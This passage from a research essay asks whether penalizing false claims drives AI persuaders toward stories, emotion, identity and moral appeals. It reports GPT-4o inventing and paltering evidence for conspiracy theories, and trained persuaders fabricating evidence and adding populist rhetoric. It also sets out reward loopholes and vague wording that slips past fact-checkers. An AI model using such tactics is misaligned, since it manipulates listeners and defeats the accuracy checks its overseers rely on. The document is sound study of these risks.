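| A true figure and a wrong date | 50% | 5% | 3% | 3 points, then 1 point |

The story ranks first on the accuracy check, but it leaves the resident much further from the truth. She infers from it that crashes like Sam's are common. A fact-checker has nothing to correct, because Sam's crash happened as described.

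The same story could also make someone's beliefs more accurate. A resident who thought serious crashes never happened and raised her guess from 0% to 3% would end up closer to the truth. The effect depends on what the listener believed before and how far the story moves her, and neither appears in the message.

The numbers are invented, but people do draw general conclusions from single cases. In the product-review experiment by Graeber and colleagues, a story about one review at first moved people's guesses almost as far as a statistic about several reviews.

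Costello and colleagues similarly distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion it supports, and they suspect that the two are only weakly linked. Their evidence is that GPT-4o paltered under the truth rule, using misleading facts. A story can mislead in the same way, and it gives a checker even less to examine.

### Stories that the AI made up

In the UK policy experiments, the storytelling instruction was for models to focus on sharing personal experiences and building compelling narratives. A language model doesn't live on a street, raise children or drive to work, so it can share a personal experience only by inventing one or by presenting someone else's as its own.

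Suppose an AI persuader writes, "My daughter was nearly hit outside our house last spring." The statement is false because an AI has no daughter, and a checker could know this without searching the web. A method that scores claims by searching for evidence would look for the near miss instead, find nothing to confirm or refute it, and still have to assign a score. A score of 45 would make the claim inaccurate under Hackenburg and colleagues' rule but not false under the conspiracy study's rule. The filter might also remove the claim as unverifiable, and then it would not count at all.

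A persuader that writes "Imagine a girl called Maya" is openly offering fiction, so it has not lied. This is more honest than presenting Maya as real, but it may not protect the reader's beliefs much, since Musolff and colleagues report that beliefs formed from stories persist even in people who know the story is fiction.

The hardest case is a story about a third person, such as "A father on Alder Street told me that a car missed his son by a metre." A checker can't reject this just because the persuader is an AI, which might have read the story in a local newspaper or heard it from another user. A developer could require a persuader to give a source for any story about a real person and to label the rest as invented. A checker could then fail any story with neither, without having to find out what happened on Alder Street. This rule would not catch true stories that misrepresent how common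 an event is.

How much an invented experience misleads also depends on whether the listener knows she is talking to an AI. In the experiment that raised money for Save the Children, people did not know whether their partner was human, so an AI's claim to have a daughter would have been easy to believe.

### What listeners notice

One participant in the conspiracy experiments thought it 49% likely that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, invented evidence for the theory. By the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure and was writing about standing up to people in power. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, lowered the participant's estimate to 10%.

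People's ratings of the AI also suggest that they are poor at spotting falsehood, though the evidence comes from an extreme case, an experiment with safeguards removed. False claims were more than twice as common when GPT-4o argued for a theory as when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues found that participants still rated the two versions as almost equally unbiased. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with that version.

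The ratings are less one-sided across all four experiments. In the pooled conversations where the model did as instructed, participants rated the AI that argued against the theories somewhat higher, by 0.23 standard deviations. This advantage didn't detectably depend on how many false claims a conversation contained, so it isn't clear that people were responding to the falsehoods. None of the ratings directly measured whether participants thought the AI had told the truth.

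People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for a theory, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models had raised belief by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might be spreading something false. That caution could limit how far a misleading story spreads, but it doesn't reverse the change in the listener's own beliefs.

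Corrections worked well in these experiments. In the first two, they lowered belief by 19.2 and 15.4 points, to below its starting level. The correcting model had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Sam's story has no false claim to rebut, so the model would have the harder task of identifying what the story implied and supplying the missing figure, that 98% of streets had no serious crash.

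### Checking the kind of appeal

Researchers can have a model label the appeals that a claim checker misses, as Costello and colleagues did for the No Facts conversations. Counting claims would have shown only that the facts were gone. But these labels only describe a message, so Sam's story would get the same label whether crashes were rare or common.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine. On this definition, an appeal can be manipulative without containing a false statement, and it can do harm even when it doesn't change anyone's mind.

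The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked with the model, which argued for one side, or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the person.

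A second model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight techniques, or cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostile talk about other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels on 499 replies. These replies came from policy conversations, so the researchers counted cues only there.

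The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when told not to deceive. Fear, guilt and hostile talk about other groups were the most common cues in both versions. Even when told not to deceive, then, the model still made appeals that an accuracy check would mostly miss. The experiment had no version with the hidden goal but without that instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction made such appeals more or less common.

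One version used cues more than three times as often as the other, but their influence on policy views did not differ detectably. Both were more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while hostile talk about other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat these links as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The model may also have used fear or guilt with people who were already resisting.

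The eight cues cover only part of what a claim checker misses. In the speed-limit example, the message about the sound of brakes would probably count as an appeal to fear, and "drive like a local" might count as pressure to conform. Sam's story, most moral reframing and a calm anecdote about an invented daughter would probably pass. The test could also flag legitimate warnings. The fact that a pedestrian is more likely to die when hit at 30 mph than at 20 may frighten a driver, but it is also a good reason to slow down.

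### Asking people what they now believe

A true, calm and misleading story can pass both a claim check and a manipulation test. To find out whether it misled anyone, researchers have to ask the listeners. They can ask for a factual estimate before and after the conversation, as in the example of the 1,000 streets, and compare the errors. If *t* is the true value, *a* the estimate before and *b* the estimate after, the change in error is |*b* − *t*| − |*a* − *t*|. A positive number means that the conversation left the person less accurate. The change is 13 − 3 = 10 points for the resident who heard Sam's story and 1 − 3 = −2 for the one who heard the figure.

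The conspiracy experiments come close to this method. The researchers checked both the theory and the claims about it, and measured belief in the theory before and after. That works when the conclusion is true or false, but nobody can rate "the city should cut its speed limit" in the same way, because it depends on how people weigh safety against time. The factual questions behind it can still be answered, such as how many people are injured each year, how much longer journeys would take and how much drivers slow down when a limit changes.

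If researchers asked only about injuries, a persuader could give an accurate figure for injuries, leave out the longer journeys and get a perfect score. Researchers would need to write the questions before seeing the conversations and cover the facts that each side would rather not mention. But some of these questions would have no settled answer, and asking them before the conversation may lead people to look for the answers in it.

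This method is also slow and expensive because it needs real people. It detects harm only after the listener has seen the reply, while a claim checker can score the reply beforehand. Simulated listeners would be cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated people than in those with real participants, probably because the two groups behave differently.

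### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Another approach is to warn the listener instead of checking the text. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the last week of July, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a policy with the same chatbot. Some saw no notice, some saw an "AI-generated" label, and others saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim.

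| Notice | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said so afterwards. Learning the chatbot's aim and instructions cut its effect roughly in half. People who learned this also argued back more and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. The chatbot was the same for everyone, so how manipulated people felt depended on what they knew about it. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for examining the messages.

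Knowing that an AI aims to persuade may not be enough to make it less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it was not detectably less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's newer notice also revealed the method and the order to conceal, and people may have reacted to being deceived. They tested these elements together, so they can't separate their effects. The two studies also covered different topics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen 60 policy issues on which AI persuasion had worked well before.

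The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about stories or emotional appeals. If a notice works by making people argue back, it might work less well against a story, since people absorbed in a story seem to argue back less. But it might work better, because a listener who knows that a campaign chose Sam's crash to win her support has a reason to ask how many other streets had a crash.

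## Would training against false claims push a model towards these appeals?

In theory, training against false claims would push a model towards stories, moral appeals and emotion if the penalty is heavy enough and the model often gets its facts wrong. But no published training experiment seems to have shown this. Most reward persuasion without penalizing falsehood. The closest test penalized fabrication, but its results don't show whether the models turned to stories or emotion instead.

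### When a story scores higher than a claim

Suppose developers score each conversation by how many points it moves the listener, minus *λ* points for every false claim. In the earlier formula, a claim then adds *b* − *λq* to the score and a story of the same length adds *s*, so the claim scores higher as long as *λ* is below (*b* − *s*)/*q*.

The best available estimate of *b*, the persuasion that one claim adds, is 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found this association across their instructions, but it has not been shown to be causal. Nobody has measured *s* comparably, so the table assumes 0.10.

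| Persuader | Chance that a claim is false (*q*) | Penalty per false claim above which stories win (*λ*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use information | 38% | 0.53 points |
| The most persuasive set-up that Hackenburg and colleagues could identify | 29.7% | 0.67 points |
| The average conversation in the same experiments | 16.0% | 1.25 points |
| A persuader about as accurate as GPT-4o under a truth rule | 5% | 4.0 points |

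Training against false claims gives an accurate persuader much less incentive to switch to these appeals than it gives an inaccurate one. If developers subtracted one point per false claim, stories would score higher than GPT-4o's average claim, but evidence would still score much higher than stories for a persuader that got only 5% of its claims wrong.

Training against false claims can push a model towards these appeals if the model is also optimized for persuasion. In the average conversation, the models made 5.6 claims, about 0.9 of them inaccurate. In the most persuasive set-up, they made 22.1 claims, about 6.6 of them inaccurate. A penalty of one point per false claim would subtract less than a point in the average conversation but about 6.6 points in the most persuasive set-up, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points.

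These thresholds are rough. The uncertainty in *b* alone (0.23 to 0.38) puts the threshold for GPT-4o anywhere between 0.34 and 0.74. The calculation also treats every claim as equally risky, but a model that drops its doubtful claims first would lower its *q* as training goes on.

### Scoring a message that makes no claims

Instead of counting false claims, developers could penalize the share of claims that are false, apply one fixed penalty if a conversation contains any false claim, or add points for true claims. The choice matters most for a message with nothing to check, such as the one about the sound of brakes.

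| What developers score | Result for a message without claims | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false claims | No penalty | The model makes fewer claims, starting with the riskiest |
| Share of claims that are false | Undefined, so developers must choose a value | The model argues from evidence throughout or not at all |
| Any false claim | No penalty | Long factual conversations suffer most |
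| Number of true claims, as a bonus | No bonus | The model pads its messages with easy truths |

A penalty on the share of claims that are false can push a model to make no claims at all, if developers count a message without claims as 0% false. Suppose a conversation has room for 25 claims or 25 pieces of story, and that 38% of the claims would be false. With the values above, claims would move the listener 7.5 points and stories 2.5. The expected share of false claims is 38% whether the model makes one claim or 25, so claims after the first add no expected penalty. A mixture of claims and stories therefore always scores worse than claims alone. Making no claims avoids the penalty, and it becomes the best choice once the penalty for a conversation whose claims are all false exceeds about 13 points.

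Developers could close this loophole by giving messages without claims the model's usual penalty, as if 38% of each message were false. The model would then gain from avoiding claims only on subjects where it was less accurate than usual. But this would also penalize honest appeals to the listener's values for falsehoods they didn't contain.

A fixed penalty for making any false claim will often fall on conversations with many factual claims, even when the model is usually accurate. A persuader that gets 5% of its claims wrong has a 46% chance of making at least one false claim in a conversation of 12 claims, and a 72% chance in one of 25. After the first false claim, further ones add no penalty.

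A bonus for true claims makes evidence more attractive. A bonus of 0.1 points per true claim raises the threshold for GPT-4o from 0.53 to 0.69. But the bonus doesn't stop a persuader from choosing only true facts that favour its own side, and it rewards trivial facts as much as useful ones.

### What models trained to persuade have done

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations with real people and included no accuracy term. Using it added 1.15 claims per conversation, besides the 2.32-point gain in persuasion and the 2.22-point loss of accuracy already described. Selecting for persuasion without penalizing falsehood produced more claims, but less accurate ones.

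The extra claims probably explain only a small part of that gain. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest may come from better-chosen facts, clearer writing, warmth or stories, but counting claims can't separate their effects.

The method also gave persuaders little room to change their type of appeal. At each turn, all the candidate replies followed the same instruction, so a persuader told to use moral reframing could only choose among attempts at moral reframing. Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing among replies to different instructions would probably have been more persuasive.

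In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained the persuader itself, a small Llama model, to persuade a larger one. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high score more common, and the model learned to include more information.

In a different experiment, the persuader had almost no true evidence to use. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained three small models to convince other models of false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, not Munich. The training data paired replies that had convinced the listener with replies that had not, and the training did not penalise falsehood. GPT-4o labelled the strategy in 1,919 messages from each model, before and after training.

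| Strategy | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 70.7% → 67.5% | 15.9% → 14.1% | 17.4% → 15.2% |
| Framing (putting a point in a favourable light) | 3.2% → 3.9% | 9.3% → 13.2% | 11.9% → 17.9% |
| Affective forecasting (appealing to how the listener will feel) | 0.6% → 0.8% | 3.1% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.7% |

After training, the models used slightly less argument and slightly more framing, but hardly any more emotion. Storytelling was not among the 11 strategies, so some of it may have been counted under other labels. The training also did little to improve persuasion when the models chose their own strategy. Success rose by 1.3 percentage points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon, and fell by 3.6 for Qwen.

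A simulated election produced a clearer move towards identity and anger. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write campaign statements for real candidates. For each candidate, 20 simulated voters chose between two statements, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They told the models to stay truthful, but the training score did not measure truthfulness.

After training, more of the statements contained populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against an enemy, and more contained disinformation. For Qwen, populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% of statements to about 30%, and disinformation from 5.7% to about 7%. For Llama, populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to between 24% and 25%, and disinformation from 5.1% to 6.4%. In one case, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained models wrote of "the radical progressive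 left's assault on our Constitution".

False claims and non-evidential appeals rose together, as one would expect if both win votes and neither is penalized. Penalizing falsehood would restrain only the disinformation. El and Zou didn't test such a penalty, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the populist rhetoric would have risen further under one.

Their sales experiment, in which models wrote pitches for electronics, shows another way to get past a fact-checker. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. One trained version mentioned "high-quality materials", and another described the case as silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A checker could catch the invented silicone but would have little basis for rejecting "high-quality".

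### The closest test of the hypothesis

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade, both with and without a penalty that covers fabrication. The training used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. It sends three messages to convince a juror, played by a larger model, and the juror reports the probability of guilt after each message.

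When the score depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved, two small Qwen models became much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, the average shift rose from 49 to 86 points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The researchers then subtracted points for 11 forbidden strategies. Four involve distorting the facts, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as making threats or telling the juror what to believe. A judge model looked for each strategy, and each one it found lowered the score by 0.3, equal to 30 points of the juror's belief. The penalty was the same for one fabrication as for six.

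After this training, the models used 56.7% and 55.3% fewer forbidden strategies. Most of the drop was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove. The models still became about 27% and 26% more persuasive, compared with roughly 75% and 130% in the runs without a penalty, which used a slightly different prompt.

The 31 strategies that carried no penalty included storytelling and appeals to positive and negative emotion, shared values and social expectations. The models became more persuasive while using forbidden strategies less, so they must have found permitted ways to persuade or become better at them. But after penalty training, Wei and colleagues report comparisons only for the forbidden strategies, so the permitted ones could have been logical arguments, emotional appeals or both.

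Even a count of permitted strategies would be an imperfect test of the hypothesis. The penalty covered coercion as well as falsehood, so a change in style could have come from either. The judge also treated any invented person, object, document, date or number as a fabrication, so in this game Maya's story would have lost points but an appeal to the juror's pity would not.

The juror's instructions also favoured evidence. They said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", which made a fabrication very effective, and they told the stubborn juror to discount arguments that were "merely rhetorical". In the formula, *b* was high and *s* was low, so training on this juror would have done little to push a model towards emotion, even under a heavy penalty.

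As training without a penalty went on, the models became worse at recognizing that their own fabrications were not in the evidence. So Wei and colleagues trained them to spot fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. A model that can tell true claims from false ones may still make the false ones unless the score penalizes them.

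The models' starting point also mattered. Before applying the penalty, the researchers trained some of the models on 614 clean arguments by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. These models cut their use of forbidden strategies more, by 72.1% and 60.5%, and made larger gains in persuasion, of 31.0% and 48.5%.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does some of the time. Models favour logical appeals by default, so they might rarely try stories and stay with evidence well past the threshold at which stories would score higher. Developers who start training with examples full of stories could see the shift much sooner.

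### Simulated listeners and real ones

Training a persuader takes many conversations, so researchers usually have another model play the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues are an exception, as they trained their reward model on data from people. If simulated listeners respond to emotion or stories differently from people, training on them uses the wrong value of *s*.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared LLMs with humans on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged whether each reply changed their view.

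Replies that relied on emotion alone had changed people's minds 41.67% of the time. The models said they were persuaded by the same replies only 24.34% of the time, on average. Training on simulated listeners could therefore undervalue emotional appeals. Suppose *s* is 0.10 with people but 0.06 with simulated listeners, roughly the same ratio. The threshold for GPT-4o would then be 0.53 with people and 0.63 in simulation. With a penalty of 0.6, the model would keep to evidence in training, although stories would have scored higher with real users.

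This comparison rests on about 60 purely emotional replies, 1.0% of the sample, so the 42% figure for people is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way. The sample was built so that half of all replies had succeeded, which means 42% was below average for people too. Emotion worked better when combined with logic and credibility. Those replies changed people's minds 57.08% of the time and persuaded the models 65.93% of the time.

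Simulated listeners can also be persuaded by repetition alone. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a persuader that only repeated, at every turn, that the statement under discussion was true or false. On average, it moved an ordinary simulated listener 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's rating ended at 3% with GPT-5 and at 92% with repetition.

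This suggests that a model could respond to a factuality penalty by repeating its conclusion instead of telling stories. "The city should cut its speed limit" is an opinion with no factual claim in it. If repeating it persuades a simulated listener, training could produce a persuader that makes no false claims but convinces very few real people.

Moore and colleagues also built a more structured listener, which tracks several linked beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. The repeating persuader came second of six against the ordinary simulated listener, ahead of four leading models, but last against the structured one. The researchers warn that training on an unrealistic listener can systematically favour the wrong strategies. Their structured listener is promising but unproven. A model rated it about as human-like as real participants, but it predicted people's beliefs only slightly better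 than the ordinary one did.

In the Change My View data, the models also gave more weight than people did to appeals to credibility, such as authority or personal experience. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs less when such appeals were used more heavily, although that result came from only 32 participants. A similar pattern appeared in an earlier set of 750 debates. A persuader trained on simulated listeners might therefore learn to rely on credentials that put people off.

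Some of what a model learns from simulated audiences carries over to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That result covers one model and one task, and nobody ran the same check on the campaign statements, where populist rhetoric had increased. More realistic simulated listeners would help, but *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) names realistic simulation as one of the two main obstacles to training persuaders.

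## Is the move a success or the same risk in another form?

Replacing false claims with stories and moral arguments can be an improvement, or it can leave the same danger in a form that fact-checkers can't detect. The result depends mainly on what the dispute is about and whether the persuader hides its methods. For example, a moral argument can help someone weigh drivers' time against children's safety, but a frightening story is a bad way to tell them how many children get hurt.

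### The case for success

The clearest gain is that listeners hear fewer falsehoods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about ten inaccurate claims per conversation. At that rate, a million conversations would spread about ten million inaccurate claims, and listeners would repeat some of them to other people. A persuader that told openly invented stories would spread almost none.

The persuader would also change fewer minds, since models told to argue without facts were less than half as persuasive. That is a gain only if the persuader was leading people away from the truth. A penalty for falsehood does seem to constrain such persuaders most, but it would separate good cases from bad ones less well on policy questions, where both sides have some true evidence.

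Stories and moral reasons are also ordinary parts of public argument. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the best-known defence of them in *Inclusion and democracy* (2000). She was criticizing earlier versions of deliberative democracy, the view that a democracy needs public discussion as well as votes. She pointed out that a meeting open to everyone can still exclude people who don't speak in a calm, detached style, because others discount what they say. She called this internal exclusion.

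In *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, Chambers (2007) sets out Young's arguments for rhetoric. Young argued that speakers often use a dispassionate tone to make self-interested claims look neutral, and that demands for neutral speech tend to shut out groups with less power. She also argued that rhetoric can respond to a particular audience's needs in a way that detached speech may not. According to *Storytelling*, a page on the college course wiki Internet: Knowledge and Community, Young thought stories carry knowledge too, because they reveal the experiences and values of people in a particular social position and how society as a whole looks from there.

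In the 20 mph dispute, a city that relied only on injury figures for the affected streets would overlook Maya's near miss, which caused no injury, and a parent who drives a child to school because the road feels too dangerous to cross. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, argues that rhetoric and narrative belong in democratic deliberation as long as they meet certain baseline norms.

Young's defence fits an AI persuader badly, however. She wrote that storytelling and rhetoric "supplement argument" (quoted in Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Elements of Communicative Democracy*), whereas the persuader in the hypothesis uses them in place of argument. She valued stories because they come from people who have lived them, and an AI that invents Maya has no such experience. She also asked citizens to listen to forms of expression that "aim to co-operate and reach a solution to collective problems",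 but an AI persuader's conclusion is fixed before the conversation starts.

A defender of the move could answer that people may use an AI to say something of their own. A resident who finds writing difficult might ask a chatbot to help her write to the council about her near miss. A safeguard that penalized every emotional sentence would put her at a disadvantage, which is the kind of exclusion Young described. This is a good reason not to ban emotional language outright, but it doesn't justify a campaign's chatbot inventing a resident.

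### The case that the risk has only moved

Listeners can rebut a false statistic more easily than a true but atypical story like Sam's. The loss of influence may also apply only to opinions, because appeals to emotion and identity won at least as many signatures as facts about the issue did. A story's influence may last longer than a statistic's.

On some subjects, a story may not lose much influence over opinions either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people on whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower, in-state tuition at American state colleges. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions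 to listen, show compassion, build rapport and answer objections.

| Persuader | Effect straight away (five-point scale) | Effect five weeks later | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's story on video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |

The story was as persuasive as the chatbot on a question that is largely about fairness. Its effect did not last any longer, which counts against the fear that stories always outlast other appeals. Neither result tests the hypothesis directly. The researchers did not ban facts from the conversations, and they chose the video because it had worked well in an earlier study. The chatbot was also an older model that wasn't told to fill its messages with information.

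A weaker persuader can still matter if it costs little to use. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, although reaching people on a large scale would be harder with a chatbot. If dropping facts cut the chatbot's effect to a third and costs stayed the same, each persuaded voter would cost roughly $144 to $222, more than in an ordinary campaign.

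Defenders of the move can also argue that arguments from evidence carry some of the same risk. GPT-4o misled people about conspiracy theories with mostly true claims. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the simpler example of somebody who may have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The reply is that telling the listener the missing fact, such as the allergy or the longer journeys, can correct a misleading argument. It is less clear what would correct a feeling that Alder Street is deadly, especially as people in the company experiment were still partly influenced by stories after learning that they did not apply.

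### When does an appeal bypass judgement?

Critics of non-evidential appeals often call them manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle reviews the main theories in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026).

An emotional appeal is not manipulative just because it is emotional. One theory defines manipulation as influence that bypasses people's reasoning. This fits subliminal advertising, if it works. But it doesn't fit peer pressure and guilt trips, which are among the most familiar kinds of manipulation, because people notice them and think about them. If the theory covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, it is too broad, because graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking would count as manipulation. So might asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour.

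Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. A manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and an emotion is faulty when it doesn't fit the situation. On this theory, the message about the sound of brakes is acceptable if crashes are a serious danger on the listener's street, and manipulative if the street is quiet and safe. So whether the message is fair depends on how dangerous the street is, even though the message contains no claim to check.

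A third theory treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as sulking until a friend gives in. The identity appeal comes closest to this, because a listener who rejects "drive like a local" risks feeling like an outsider. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer a test that suits automated persuasion. They define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An appeal to guilt therefore manipulates people only while they are unaware of it, because they can take a known influence into account. Noggle objects that the target of a guilt trip usually knows exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect such cases are mostly failed attempts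 at hidden influence.

They also argue that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to make decisions for their own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by experiment that a technology reduces autonomy. The studies of AI persuasion have mostly measured changes in opinion and behaviour, which do not show whether autonomy was reduced.

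Many theories of manipulation also require the manipulator to intend something, which makes them hard to apply to an AI persuader. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influence exerted without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to the target. A model trained only on how far people's opinions move fits this definition well, whether it ends up using statistics or stories, because the training score takes no account of why opinions moved. If Klenk is right, switching between them neither creates nor removes the manipulation, and developers would have to change what they reward to remove it.

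El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by method, much as the Gemini study of manipulative cues did. For them, manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They separate process harm, the damage to decision-making, from outcome harm, the damage from what the person then does. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, as with the allergic child, but on their account only manipulation causes process harm.

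They also rank persuasive mechanisms by how likely they are to cause process harm, though they admit the order is inexact. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as pressure to conform and fearmongering, rank highest. One form of fearmongering is to treat isolated incidents as trends. A persuader would do this if it used Sam's crash to suggest that the whole city is dangerous. Selective use of facts ranks in the middle. Personalization ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests need not damage their judgement.

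The shift the hypothesis predicts could move a persuader either way in this ranking. Replacing one-sided statistics with moral reframing moves it down, and replacing them with Sam's story moves it up.

### Matching the appeal to the question

That split verdict supports a third view, that whether the move is good depends on the case. The speed-limit dispute raises questions about values as well as facts about injuries and journey times, such as how many seconds of drivers' time are worth one broken leg, and who should bear the risk. Moral reframing addresses these value questions directly. A story can show what an injury means for a family, but not how often injuries happen.

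People who see the move as a success can fairly reply that a weak story does less damage than a strong lie, even on a factual question. When the standard GPT-4o could invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 11.9 points. A version without facts that kept 22% to 41% of that effect would raise belief by roughly 3 to 5 points. This estimate mixes results from different experiments, but it suggests that the harm would shrink a good deal. The estimate is not clearly lower than the 4.6 points by which GPT-4o raised belief under the truth rule, so most of the benefit may come from stopping the lies, whatever replaces them.

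Those who think the risk has only moved can reply that a persuader chooses which question the listener thinks about. "You don't need figures to know that a child's life matters" is true, but it draws attention away from whether a lower limit would save any lives. A listener may feel she has settled the whole dispute when she has settled only the part nobody contested. The third view works only if someone checks that the persuader dealt with the facts the decision depends on, and the two sides may disagree about which facts those are.

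The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Taken literally, this would rule out most moral and emotional appeals by an AI, since it is doubtful that a language model shares anyone's fear. A more workable version would apply the condition to the campaign that uses the model. A campaign that really thinks driving carries duties could then use moral reframing, letting a chatbot stress responsibility to one voter and fairness to another, but a campaign that believes neither and picks whichever works could not.

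### Four tests on the 20 mph messages

Four questions help to tell a success from the same risk in another form: does influence fall, do listeners end up with truer beliefs, would the appeal still work if listeners were told about it, and can they contest it? The table applies these questions to the five messages.

| Message | Does influence fall? | Truer beliefs? | Survives disclosure? | Can the listener contest it? |
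|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (injuries, journey times, energy) | No, this is the comparison | Yes, if the figures are real | Mostly | Yes, by checking the figures or adding others |
| Story (Maya) | Probably, but less for parents nearby | Not about how common near misses are | Only as an illustration | Partly, by asking how typical it is |
| Moral reframing (drivers' duties) | Probably, for opinions | Little change | Yes, if the campaign accepts the reason | Yes, by rejecting the premise |
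| Identity (drive like a local) | Unclear for opinions, little for signatures | No, and it may mislead about locals | Poorly | With difficulty |
| Emotion (the sound of brakes) | Probably for opinions, little for signatures | Only if the fear fits the danger | If the danger is real | Partly, by asking how likely a crash is |

The entries on influence are extrapolations, because the experiments that banned facts did not test each appeal separately. A fall in influence is the least reliable of the four signs of success. If the evidence message is true and covers the longer journeys, replacing it with something weaker leaves people less informed. A fall in influence matters more when the persuader had been misleading people.

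Moral reframing does little harm to the accuracy of a listener's beliefs because it doesn't change their estimates of injuries and journey times. But it also doesn't correct estimates that were badly wrong. The identity message is more misleading than it looks because it implies that long-time residents already slow down by the school. A listener might conclude that the street is safer than it is, or that only newcomers cause the problem.

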